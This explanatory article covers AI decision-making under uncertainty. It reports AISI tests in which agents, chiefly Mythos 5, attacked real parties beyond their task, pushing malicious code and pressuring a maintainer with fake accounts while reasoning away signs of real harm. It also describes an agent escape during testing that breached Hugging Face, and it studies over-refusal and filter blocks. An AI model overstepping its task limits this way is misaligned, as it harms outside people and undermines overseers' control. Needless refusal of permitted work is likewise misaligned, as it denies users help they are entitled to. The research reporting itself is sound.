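The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs to Mythos 5, out of the model's 43. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and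 used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in these tests, and safeguards against cyber misuse were off.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI's researchers then replayed the incident in a simulator with no internet connection. They edited the notes that the model carried forward from its earlier work to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 would usually acknowledge, if asked, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm someone, but it kept attacking. Even with 16 edits, it attacked in every sample.

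A direct instruction had far more effect. When the researchers also added a section to the notes telling the model not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 samples. The three exceptions are alarming, though developers would normally put such a rule in their own instructions or the user's request, where a model might give it more weight. Information about the harm changed Mythos 5's answers when it was questioned but had much less effect on its actions, so developers can't count on the model to infer a limit from the consequences of crossing it.

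Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven tested in the replay often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, this gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, so its size depends partly on the question.

Some of this was inattention. Depending on the model, 43% to 89% of the runs with an attack contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

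When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, the models often gave bad reasons for saying no. Mythos 5, for example, took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random confusion would have produced some mistakes in the other direction. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably to finish the task.

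### Restraint for different reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to test how widespread the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to attack an outside party, and the main reason it gave in runs where it did not.

| Model | Attempted the attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
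| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but their reasons suggest that only Opus 5.5 was cautious. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, and it might behave differently if attacking became easier. A low rate of harmful action can result from a lack of ability, and a more capable successor may not have that limitation.

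The results for the newest models are hard to interpret. The newer Claude models often raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of their alignment, whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have improved, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on a real network. Its attacks still broke the limits of its assigned task.

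The rates also vary a lot with the scenario. In Anthropic's replication, which had no solution within the permitted limits, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 roughly 30% of the time. AISI's figures for those two newer models were 1% and 0.3%. Neither set of numbers is a good estimate of how often the models would do this in ordinary use. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked the model to conduct a cyberattack, and the safeguards on its released products would probably have blocked most of these incidents. But the results count against the idea that tuned models are cautious whenever something is uncertain.

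It is unclear how much of this comes from reward tuning. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect training that favours finishing the task, but they had no access to the training process and call their evidence indirect. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning records, but the rate didn't rise as training went on, which suggests the rewards weren't directly reinforcing it. When Anthropic added more alignment exercises to the same kind of training, biased reasoning became less common on a separate test. As with attitudes to risk, the effect seems to depend on which behaviour is rewarded.

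### Overlooking and avoiding

On ordinary questions, models mostly overlook uncertainty or choose one interpretation without saying so. In the cybersecurity tests, some agents never considered that they might harm real people, while others raised the possibility but found reasons to dismiss it. Claude Code's habit of stopping to ask questions is the closest behaviour to ambiguity avoidance, but a user is present to answer and its training encourages questions.

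This doesn't necessarily contradict the urn experiments, where most tuned models chose known odds. Those prompts made the model choose between a known and an unknown urn side by side. A user's question offers no such comparison, since the model sees a request and one reading that seems natural. Fox and Tversky found that people mostly stop minding unknown odds when they have no known odds to compare them with. Nobody has shown that language models work the same way, but it would explain how a model could reject the unknown urn nearly every time and still guess which *Annie* the user meant.

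Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same unclear task in two forms, one with only the task and one that adds an explicit choice between going ahead and asking the user first. If the agent asked far more often when given the choice, its main problem would be failing to notice the uncertainty, and a well-timed reminder might be enough. A reminder would help less with a model like Mythos 5, which kept attacking even though it had written in its notes that the target was a real person.

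## When is caution under unknown odds the right choice?

A model that detects uncertainty still needs a rule for acting on it. Economists have proposed several rules for choosing when the odds are unknown, and different rules can lead to different responses to the same request.

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Most people want to avoid an accident, but a few want to hurt someone. The model can comply in full, give a limited answer that lists products to keep apart without explaining what they produce, or refuse. Its best estimate is that 1% of these requests are malicious, but the evidence is thin and the true rate could be from 0.1% to 5%. The table gives invented payoffs and the average payoff per request at three possible rates.

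| Response | If benign | If malicious | Average at 0.1% | Average at 1% | Average at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | +1 | −30 | 0.969 | 0.69 | −0.55 |
| Limited answer | +0.5 | −2 | 0.498 | 0.475 | 0.375 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a fraction *h* of requests is malicious, complying is worth 1 − 31*h* on average and the limited answer is worth 0.5 − 2.5*h*. Complying is the best response when *h* is below about 1.8%, and it is still better than refusing until *h* reaches about 3.2%. Both thresholds fall within the range of possible rates, so the right response depends on how the model handles not knowing *h*.

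### Rules for choosing without known odds

Expected utility theory gives each possible state of the world *s* a single probability *P*(*s*) and ranks options by

Σ *P*(*s*) *u*(*s*),

where *u*(*s*) is the payoff in that state. The model uses its best estimate of 1%, ignores the range, and complies, because 0.69 is the highest average in that column.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule replaces the single probability with a set *C* of probabilities that the decision maker considers possible. An option's value is its average payoff under the least favourable of them:

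min over *P* in *C* of Σ *P*(*s*) *u*(*s*).

Complying is now worth −0.55, so the model gives the limited answer, which is worth 0.375 at worst. If no limited answer is available, it refuses, because refusing is worth 0.

That last result assumes there is no penalty for refusing. Suppose instead that refusing a benign user carries a penalty of 0.6. Refusing is then worth −0.6(1 − *h*), which falls to about −0.60 when nearly all users are benign. Complying is still worth −0.55 at worst, so if a limited answer isn't an option, complying is now the maxmin choice because its worst case is better.

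None of these maxmin choices depends on the 1% estimate. With the original payoffs, only the 5% ceiling matters, and lowering it to 1.5% would make the model comply. But it isn't obvious where the ceiling should come from. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2024), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, explain that a larger set can mean either that the decision maker has less information or that they are more cautious. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, object to mixing beliefs and attitudes in this way because it makes it hard to ask what would happen if someone with the same information became more cautious.

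A weighted version of the rule, which goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, makes the attitude a separate number. It values an option at

*w* × (worst average) + (1 − *w*) × (best average),

where *w* is 1 for a complete pessimist. In the example, the model complies if *w* is below about 0.34 and otherwise gives the limited answer. If the limited answer is unavailable, it refuses only when *w* is above about 0.64.

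The smooth model of Klibanoff and colleagues uses the whole range instead of its two ends. It gives each possible set of odds *P* its own probability μ(*P*) and values an option at

Σ μ(*P*) φ(Σ *P*(*s*) *u*(*s*)).

The inner sum is the option's average payoff if *P* is correct. The function φ converts that average into a score. If φ is a straight line, the rule gives the same choices as expected utility. If φ bends downward, so that a drop in the average lowers the score more than an equal rise raises it, the decision maker is ambiguity averse.

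Suppose the malicious rate is either 0.1% or 5%, with an 18% chance of the higher figure, which keeps the average at about 1%. Let φ(*x*) be −exp(−*kx*), where a larger *k* means more ambiguity aversion. The table lists, for each option, the guaranteed payoff that would have the same score.

| Strength of aversion (*k*) | Comply | Limited answer |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.69 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.465 | 0.474 |
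| 3 | 0.00 | 0.471 |
| Very large | −0.55 | 0.375 |

The model switches to the limited answer when *k* is just under 1, but it would prefer refusing to complying only once *k* reached about 3. The last row matches the maxmin rule, which Klibanoff and colleagues describe as the extreme case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed another rule for decision makers who have a best estimate *P*₀ but suspect that it is wrong. It values an option at

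min over *P* of [Σ *P*(*s*) *u*(*s*) + θ × KL(*P*, *P*₀)],

where KL is the divergence from the formula for reward tuning. One can picture an opponent who chooses the worst possible odds but pays a penalty for moving them away from *P*₀. With θ at 100, the opponent raises the malicious rate only to 1.4%, and complying is worth 0.64. With θ at 30, the rate becomes 2.8%, complying is worth 0.46, and the limited answer is slightly better at 0.47. With θ at 15, the rate becomes 7.4% and complying is worth nothing.

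*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) presents this rule and the maxmin rule as cases of a general rule that assigns a penalty to each set of odds. For maxmin, the penalty is zero for odds in the set *C* and infinite for all others.

In reward tuning, the KL penalty limits how far the model's answers move from the reference model, whereas in Hansen and Sargent's rule it limits how pessimistic the odds can become. Using the penalty in tuning therefore doesn't show that the model is ambiguity averse. The minimum in Hansen and Sargent's rule also equals −θ log Σ *P*₀(*s*) exp(−*u*(*s*)/θ), which is the formula for constant absolute risk aversion, a dislike of gambling that doesn't change with wealth. So in this example, the model's choices alone wouldn't show whether it distrusted the 1% estimate or disliked gambles with known odds.

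Economists still dispute whether human ambiguity aversion is rational, and these rules don't always describe it well. In an experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, most subjects chose plans that the expected utility, maxmin, smooth and Hansen–Sargent rules all exclude. For a developer, the more practical question is whether a system that follows a pessimistic rule gets better results, which machine learning researchers have studied in several settings.

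### Pessimism in machine learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed record of past decisions, without letting it try anything itself. Imagine a hospital's records in which one treatment worked for 80% of patients and another for 70%, but only 5 patients had the first and 500 had the second. An agent that trusts the averages will pick the first treatment. The algorithm in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) instead subtracts a penalty from each option's average:

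√(log(2*A*/δ) / 2*N*).

Here *A* is the number of options, *N* is how many times the chosen option appears in the records, and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at 5%, the penalties are about 0.66 and 0.07, which gives scores of 0.14 and 0.63, so the agent picks the second treatment.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives a short proof of why this works. Let *R* be an option's true value and *R*⁻ its lower estimate. If the agent picks option *b* when the best option is *a*, then

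*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*) ≤ *R*(*a*) − *R*⁻(*b*) ≤ *R*(*a*) − *R*⁻(*a*).

The first step holds because *b*'s true value is at least its lower estimate, and the second because *b* had the highest lower estimate. The agent can therefore lose no more than the amount by which it underestimated the best option. If the agent chose by average estimates instead, an error about any option could mislead it, even an option that rarely appears in the records. The proof assumes that the true values are at least their lower estimates, and the result is useful only if the records contain plenty of data on at least one good option.

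An agent that cares only about its average result has reason to be wary of options with little data. When there are many such options, some will look good by luck, and the one with the highest average tends to be one of these. The agent therefore has reason to expect that an impressive but poorly measured option is worse than it looks. Avoiding the option for that reason isn't ambiguity aversion under the definition used for the urns, even if it leads to the same choices.

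The advantage of caution also depends on the agent being unable to experiment. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that agents that can experiment usually raise their estimates of uncertain options so that they try them and learn. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that, for agents that cannot experiment, pessimism (lowering those estimates) has close to the best possible worst-case guarantee on a standard class of sequential problems. But *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) treats it as an open question whether pessimism beats optimism for these agents on every individual problem.

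Distributionally robust training applies the maxmin idea to prediction. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error on its data. Bariletto and colleagues treat this as the counterpart of expected utility, and training against the worst of several possible data distributions as the counterpart of ambiguity-averse choice. In Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues' *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), the possible distributions are mixtures of known groups, so training minimises

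max over groups *g* of (average error in *g*).

One of Sagawa and colleagues' tasks was to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs, with groups defined by hair colour and gender. A normally trained network was right 94.8% of the time overall but only 41.1% of the time in its worst group. Switching to the worst-group objective made no difference at first, because the network already classified nearly every training photograph correctly, including those in the smallest group. When they stopped training early, the robust network reached 88.3% in its worst group, compared with 25.0% for a network trained on average error and stopped early. The robust network's overall accuracy was about three points lower. The method needs a group label for every training example, and the worst-case objective covers only mixtures of those groups.

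Inverse reward design deals with an uncertain goal. In Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues' *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava, which the designer never considered. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. It assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(*k* × average true reward in training),

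where the average is over the behaviour that the written reward would produce in the training environment, and a higher *k* means a more competent designer. Since training contained no lava, a true reward that punishes lava fits the evidence as well as one that ignores it.

A robot that recognises this uncertainty also needs an aversion to it to stay out of the lava. If crossing the lava were equally likely to earn −10, 0 or +10, the average would be zero, and a robot that maximised average reward would take any shortcut across. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to add this aversion, such as choosing the route with the best worst-case reward across the plausible goals. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, such a robot went around the lava, while one that followed the written reward drove through it. The approach assumes that the robot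 has information about the training environment and that the written reward worked well there. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes, the robot must also be able to start with probabilities for the possible true rewards and update them.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed for dangers that its designers can't list in advance. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of the world. It selects the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%, and follows the plan with the highest worst-case value across them. A mentor, who could be a person, takes over when the agent estimates that the mentor might do much better, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

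The proof relies on a pessimistic twin of the true model. The twin makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no observation can count against the twin, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it among the models it considers. Causing the event would be worth nothing in the worst case, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. If *w* is the probability that the agent initially gives the twin and ε is the share of belief that it leaves out, the chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

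ε/*w*.

This holds even if nobody can describe the event in advance. But if *w* is one in a million, leaving out 5% of belief guarantees nothing, and getting the chance below 1% requires ε to be one in a hundred million. Watching the mentor for a while first can raise *w*. The same argument applies to a welcome event that has never happened, such as a new cure, so the agent sticks to precedent even when the precedent is bad.

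Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its requests for help become rare. These results assume that the true model is among those the agent considers, and avoiding a catastrophe altogether requires a mentor who won't cause it. The performance results don't specify how long the agent will take to reach the mentor's level. Running the agent exactly is infeasible except with very simple sets of models.

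### Conditions that favour caution

Caution is worth more when the agent can't undo a mistake. Suppose an untried action either gains 1 point every time or loses 1 point every time, with equal probability, and the agent has 100 turns. If it can stop after a bad first try, trying the action is worth

½ × 100 − ½ × 1 = 49.5

points on average. If a bad first try locks in the loss for all 100 turns, trying it is worth nothing, and any reliable alternative that earns even a little is better. Expected utility alone gives this result, so an agent doesn't need to be ambiguity averse to be careful about irreversible actions.

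A pessimistic agent can't always identify the careful action, though. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a problem with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent doesn't know which is which, so both have the same worst case and a maxmin agent has no reason to prefer either. Their agent instead asks a mentor in unfamiliar situations and reuses the advice in similar ones. Over time, its average shortfall from the mentor's performance and its rate of asking both fall to zero.

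The guarantee assumes that similar situations call for similar actions. Progress can also be extremely slow. If describing a situation takes *n* numbers, the bound on the total shortfall after *T* steps grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). With ten numbers, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps.

Caution sacrifices less when the model has a good fallback. In the cleaning example, the limited answer scores 0.215 points less per request than complying if the best estimate is right, and 0.925 more if the rate of malicious requests is 5%. If refusal is the only alternative, caution scores 0.69 less in the first case and 0.55 more in the second. The limited answer is also better than tossing a coin to decide between complying and refusing. Both average 0.5 points on benign requests, but on malicious ones the coin toss loses an average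 of 15 and the limited answer loses only 2. Developers may therefore gain more from designing better limited answers than from adjusting how pessimistic a model is.

Cheap questions help for a similar reason. Suppose that for a cost of *c* the model could find out for certain whether a request was malicious, then comply if it was benign and refuse otherwise. Compared with complying every time, checking gains

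30*h* − *c*.

At the best estimate of 1%, a check is worth making if *c* is below 0.3. A maxmin model would make the check for any *c* up to 0.575, because it compares the check with a limited answer at a 5% rate. These thresholds overstate the value of asking the user directly, since a malicious user can lie. If half of malicious users got through, the check would gain only 15*h* − *c*. Users usually have no reason to lie, though, when asked which meaning they intended.

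Small chances of disaster accumulate when an agent acts repeatedly. An agent with a 99.99% chance of avoiding disaster at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 10,000 steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore judge an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. They prove that in general any agent either keeps asking its mentor for help or, in the worst case, is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The rate of asking can safely fall to zero only if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and similar situations call for similar actions.

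The other problem arises when many copies of a model share the same mistaken estimate. Suppose they comply with a million requests about cleaning products. If the malicious rate is known to be 1% and requests are independent, the average payoff will almost certainly be between 0.68 and 0.70. If the rate could be either 0.1% or 5%, as in the smooth example, there is an 82% chance that the average will be about 0.97 and an 18% chance that it will be about −0.55. More requests reduce the effect of ordinary risk, but not the ambiguity about the shared rate.

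This gives ambiguity aversion a justification it lacks in a single urn bet. Suppose a developer cares about the overall result of a policy, and a large loss is more than twice as bad as a loss half its size, perhaps because hospitals can treat only so many poisonings at once. The developer would score each possible average with a downward-bending φ and weight the score by that average's probability, as the smooth model does. A developer who cares only about the expected total would still comply.

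### When caution backfires

Doing nothing can be the dangerous choice. A surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation because its readings look unfamiliar may kill the patient. A model that refuses to discuss mixed cleaning products may be refusing someone whose child has just breathed the fumes. Whoever assigns the payoffs can easily miss this, because a harmful answer leaves a record that others can trace to the model, while a person who is turned away may simply leave. If the designer then enters refusal as zero, both expected utility and the maxmin rule will recommend it too often. (How often current models refuse harmless requests is a separate, empirical question.)

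Pessimism also stops being useful when the model allows for too wide a range of possibilities. Suppose it treats any malicious rate from 0% to 100% as possible. Complying is then worth −30 at worst, the limited answer −2 and refusing −0.6, so the model refuses however innocent the request seems. Now suppose it also allows that any response, including a refusal, could end in a poisoning, which scores −30. All three options then have the same worst case, so the maxmin rule can't be used to choose between them.

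Researchers have seen milder versions of this problem. Sagawa and colleagues restricted their worst cases to known groups because broader sets can produce "overly pessimistic models" that prepare for implausible conditions. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Their agent calls the mentor when every plan looks worthless, but a chatbot may have nobody to call. The smooth model avoids some of these difficulties by giving unlikely odds less weight, but someone still has to choose that weight.

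A cautious agent may also never learn that its caution was unnecessary. *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (2021) analyses an agent that repeatedly chooses between a familiar option and an uncertain one. Ambiguity aversion acts as a fixed penalty on each use of the uncertain option, however promising that option has come to look. The agent therefore experiments less and may give up on a good option too soon. *Pessimism Traps and Algorithmic Interventions* (2024) describes a similar pattern in people who pass over an ambitious goal for a reasonable alternative and so never get evidence that could correct their low expectations.

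Reward tuning could create the same trap. If a model almost always refuses a type of request, training rarely samples a full answer, and so rarely reinforces one even if raters would reward it. A supervised trial could provide the missing evidence. Suppose the model complied with 100 requests about cleaning products and reviewers could later establish which were malicious. If the true rate were 5%, the trial would lose about 55 points on average and have a 99.4% chance of including at least one malicious request. If the rate were 0.1%, that chance would be only about 10%. A trial with no malicious requests would be strong evidence against the 5% rate, and the model could then use a lower ceiling for all later requests.

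## Why do cautious models refuse harmless requests?

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, some models have refused to tell programmers how to kill a process, which just means stopping a program, because of the word "kill". A refusal rate alone doesn't show how common this is, so testers use both harmless and harmful prompts and report an error rate for each. Both rates are needed because a model could avoid one type of error entirely by refusing everything or answering everything.

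XSTest, released by Paul Röttger and colleagues in 2023, has 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming and 200 harmful ones for contrast. Justin Cui and colleagues followed in 2024 with OR-Bench, which has about 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but aren't. They found that models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain over-refusal by comparing the model to a detector with an adjustable threshold. In a hypothetical example, a model gives every request a danger score, and the scores of harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres two standard deviations apart. To catch 99% of the harmful requests, the model has to refuse about 63% of the harmless ones. To catch 90%, it has to refuse about 24%. If it learns to tell the two kinds apart better, so that the centres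 are four standard deviations apart, it can catch 99% of the harmful requests while refusing fewer than 5% of the harmless ones. A low over-refusal rate can therefore come from a more lenient threshold or from better judgement, and finding out which requires also measuring how often the model accepts harmful requests.

Anthropic's system cards, published with new models, report that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model while still handling harmful requests well, which suggests better judgement. Claude Mythos 5.1 also rarely over-refused, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, which looks more like a lenient threshold for refusing. These are the developer's own tests, but they suggest that the trade-off in OR-Bench between safety and over-refusal isn't fixed.

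### Refusals by the model and blocks by filters

Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5 that the model has very low over-refusal on topics such as user wellbeing and bias, but many users thought it refused too much. After the June 2026 release, SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who complained, "It rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related."

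Most of the difference comes from classifiers outside the model, which are smaller AI systems that Anthropic runs to check requests and outputs for dangerous content. When a classifier flags something, a less capable model answers instead of Fable. To the user, this looks like Fable refusing, although Fable may have answered the request.

The measured rate of these blocks depends heavily on the questions asked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says that the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, while testers running Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, reported them on about 35% of tasks. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. These figures can all be right because most people never ask about biological or computer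 viruses.

Anthropic had set the filters this way on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. In biology, the margin covered almost everything. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained it. In testing, this cut biology-related switches by about 85%. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly reach Fable, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests (those with both good and bad uses), but it didn't publish the miss rates, so it's unclear how much more accurate the classifier had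 become.

If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks will be harmless. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. About 98% of the requests it blocks are then harmless, so users' complaints alone can't show that the filter is badly made.

Making a filter visible to users can also make it less precise. In an apology quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it had first hidden some safeguards from users because it could target hidden ones more narrowly. It later decided this was wrong and made them visible. Visible safeguards are easier to work around, so the company expected more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

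### What makes refusals brittle

The same model can also refuse a prompt in one run and comply in another. Erik Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four open models on 876 harmful prompts, using 20 combinations of random seed and sampling temperature (which controls how varied the output is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got a refusal in some runs and compliance in others. Responses to harmless prompts near the boundary presumably vary as well. If a model refuses a type of harmless request 10% of the time, a test that tries it once will probably miss the problem, but someone who sends 20 such requests has an 88% chance of being refused at least once.

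Output narrowing should make a model more consistent across seeds, but it can also make it more sensitive to wording. As a made-up example, suppose a model is equally likely to answer or refuse when it estimates a 5% chance of harm, and rewording a request raises its estimate from 4% to 6%. An indecisive model's refusal rate might rise from 40% to 60%. If tuning made the model ten times as decisive without moving the threshold, the same rewording would raise the refusal rate from 2% to 98%. A user would then usually get an answer to one wording and a refusal to the other, even though the two look like the same question.

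Single words can also cause a different kind of mistake. Guo and colleagues gave three chatbots a question from a user who had a small but deep wound from a softball bat and had heard that bats carry rabies. Gemini usually told the user to seek immediate medical attention, and Qwen gave similar advice. Both answered as if the bat were an animal. GPT-5 identified it as sports equipment, although it sometimes still mentioned treatment in case the user meant the animal. Guo and colleagues chose this question as an adversarial example and warn that other wordings might give different results.

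Research on the internal workings of language models suggests that refusing a request is partly separate from judging it to be harmful. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) identified a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Adding this pattern artificially made the models refuse harmless requests. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) identified a different pattern for harmfulness. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal pattern tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of the request. A refusal therefore doesn't prove that the model judged the request to be dangerous, let alone that it weighed unknown odds.

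Reward tuning does not always make models refuse more. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained small versions of OLMo 2, with about a billion parameters, and measured how often they refused harmful prompts at each stage. The models learned to refuse from instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals. Direct preference optimisation on a general dataset then reduced refusals by an average of 32 percentage points in models that had finished pretraining on ordinary web pages. Refusals fell by 24 points in models that had finished pretraining on text about safety, although the two groups had behaved almost identically just before preference training. Reinforcement learning on a mathematical task, finding greatest common divisors, also reduced refusals, and again the reduction was smaller in the models trained on safety text.

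The prompts were harmful, so the models were becoming less safe rather than less prone to over-refusal. But the result is evidence against the idea that optimising for reward produces refusals by itself. Developers could well get the opposite result if they include many comparisons in which raters prefer a refusal.

### Over-caution in health advice

A model can answer a question and still be too cautious if it adds constant warnings. Guo and colleagues argue that such warnings can harm people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), who may already spend hours seeking reassurance. In August 2025 they asked the public web versions of three chatbots 21 questions, based on the past, present or hypothetical worries of two of the researchers, who have or have had OCD. The table counts the answers with each feature.

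| Feature of the answer | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested an unnecessary medical visit | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| Emphasised the worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Refused | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledged that the danger was low | 13 | 21 | 20 |

One user described chest pain that doctors had evaluated more than 20 times and found benign. The doctors had advised against seeking further reassurance. Gemini replied that it wasn't a medical professional and that the user should see a provider if worried, which is roughly what the doctors had advised against. GPT-5 advised against an emergency visit, explained how to manage the anxiety, and listed symptoms that would change its advice.

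The sample is small, and one of the people who wrote the questions also labelled the answers. A second rater checked ten answers and agreed only moderately. It also isn't always obvious what would count as an improvement. Telling an anxious user not to worry may bring relief for an hour but strengthen the habit of asking, so Guo and colleagues counted direct reassurance as neither good nor bad.

The evidence of harm is indirect. Guo and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people with high health anxiety felt worse after checking their symptoms online, while people with low anxiety felt better. They also list physical dangers, such as unnecessary tests, excessive cleaning that damages the skin, and avoiding clinics for fear of contamination. The researchers concede that chatbots probably wouldn't recommend most of these, but more anxiety could lead to them. Nobody in this work followed users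 to see what happened after a cautious answer or a refusal.

Guo and colleagues reject the argument that over-caution does the least harm overall. They argue that a model with better judgement could reassure anxious users without endangering anyone else. This is a persuasive reason for developers to aim for better judgement, but it doesn't settle what a model should do while its judgement is still poor. Guo and colleagues accept that erring towards caution may be acceptable as a temporary compromise.

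### Safe completions

OpenAI has tried to avoid the choice between answering and refusing. It used to train its models to do one or the other depending on the user's apparent intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's researchers describe a method that instead judges the safety of the model's answer, and they used it for GPT-5. During reward tuning, an answer's reward is roughly

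helpfulness × safety.

Suppose helpfulness and safety are each scored from 0 to 1. A detailed answer that breaks the safety rules might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A polite refusal that points to other resources might score 0.2 and 1, for a reward of 0.2. An answer that explains the general principle but omits dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. This reward therefore favors the most useful answer that is still safe, much like the limited answer about cleaning products.

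OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its predecessor o3, which had learned to answer or refuse, and also ran a controlled experiment with the two training methods. In both comparisons, the new method made the models safer, especially on dual-use prompts, reduced the severity of the remaining failures, and made the models substantially more helpful. The controlled experiment is the better evidence because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. GPT-5 never refused in the health test, which fits these results, but Qwen never refused either.

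Training a model on its outputs rather than on the user's intent also changes what information it needs. A model trained on intent has to infer whether the person asking about fireworks is a hobbyist or a bomber, and the conversation may not contain enough information to tell. If it is trained on outputs, it has to assess whether its own paragraph would help a bomber. That assessment can still be wrong, but the model has access to the text it is assessing.

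### Security work and verified access

Partial answers are less useful in computer security, where a defender often needs the same details as an attacker. In July 2026, autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI models were behind the attack, and Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026) describes it as an unintended escape during testing.

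Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the commercial models it first tried would not process. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. According to Fortune, the commercial models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face attributes the blocks to the providers' guardrails, so filters outside the models may have caused many of these refusals.

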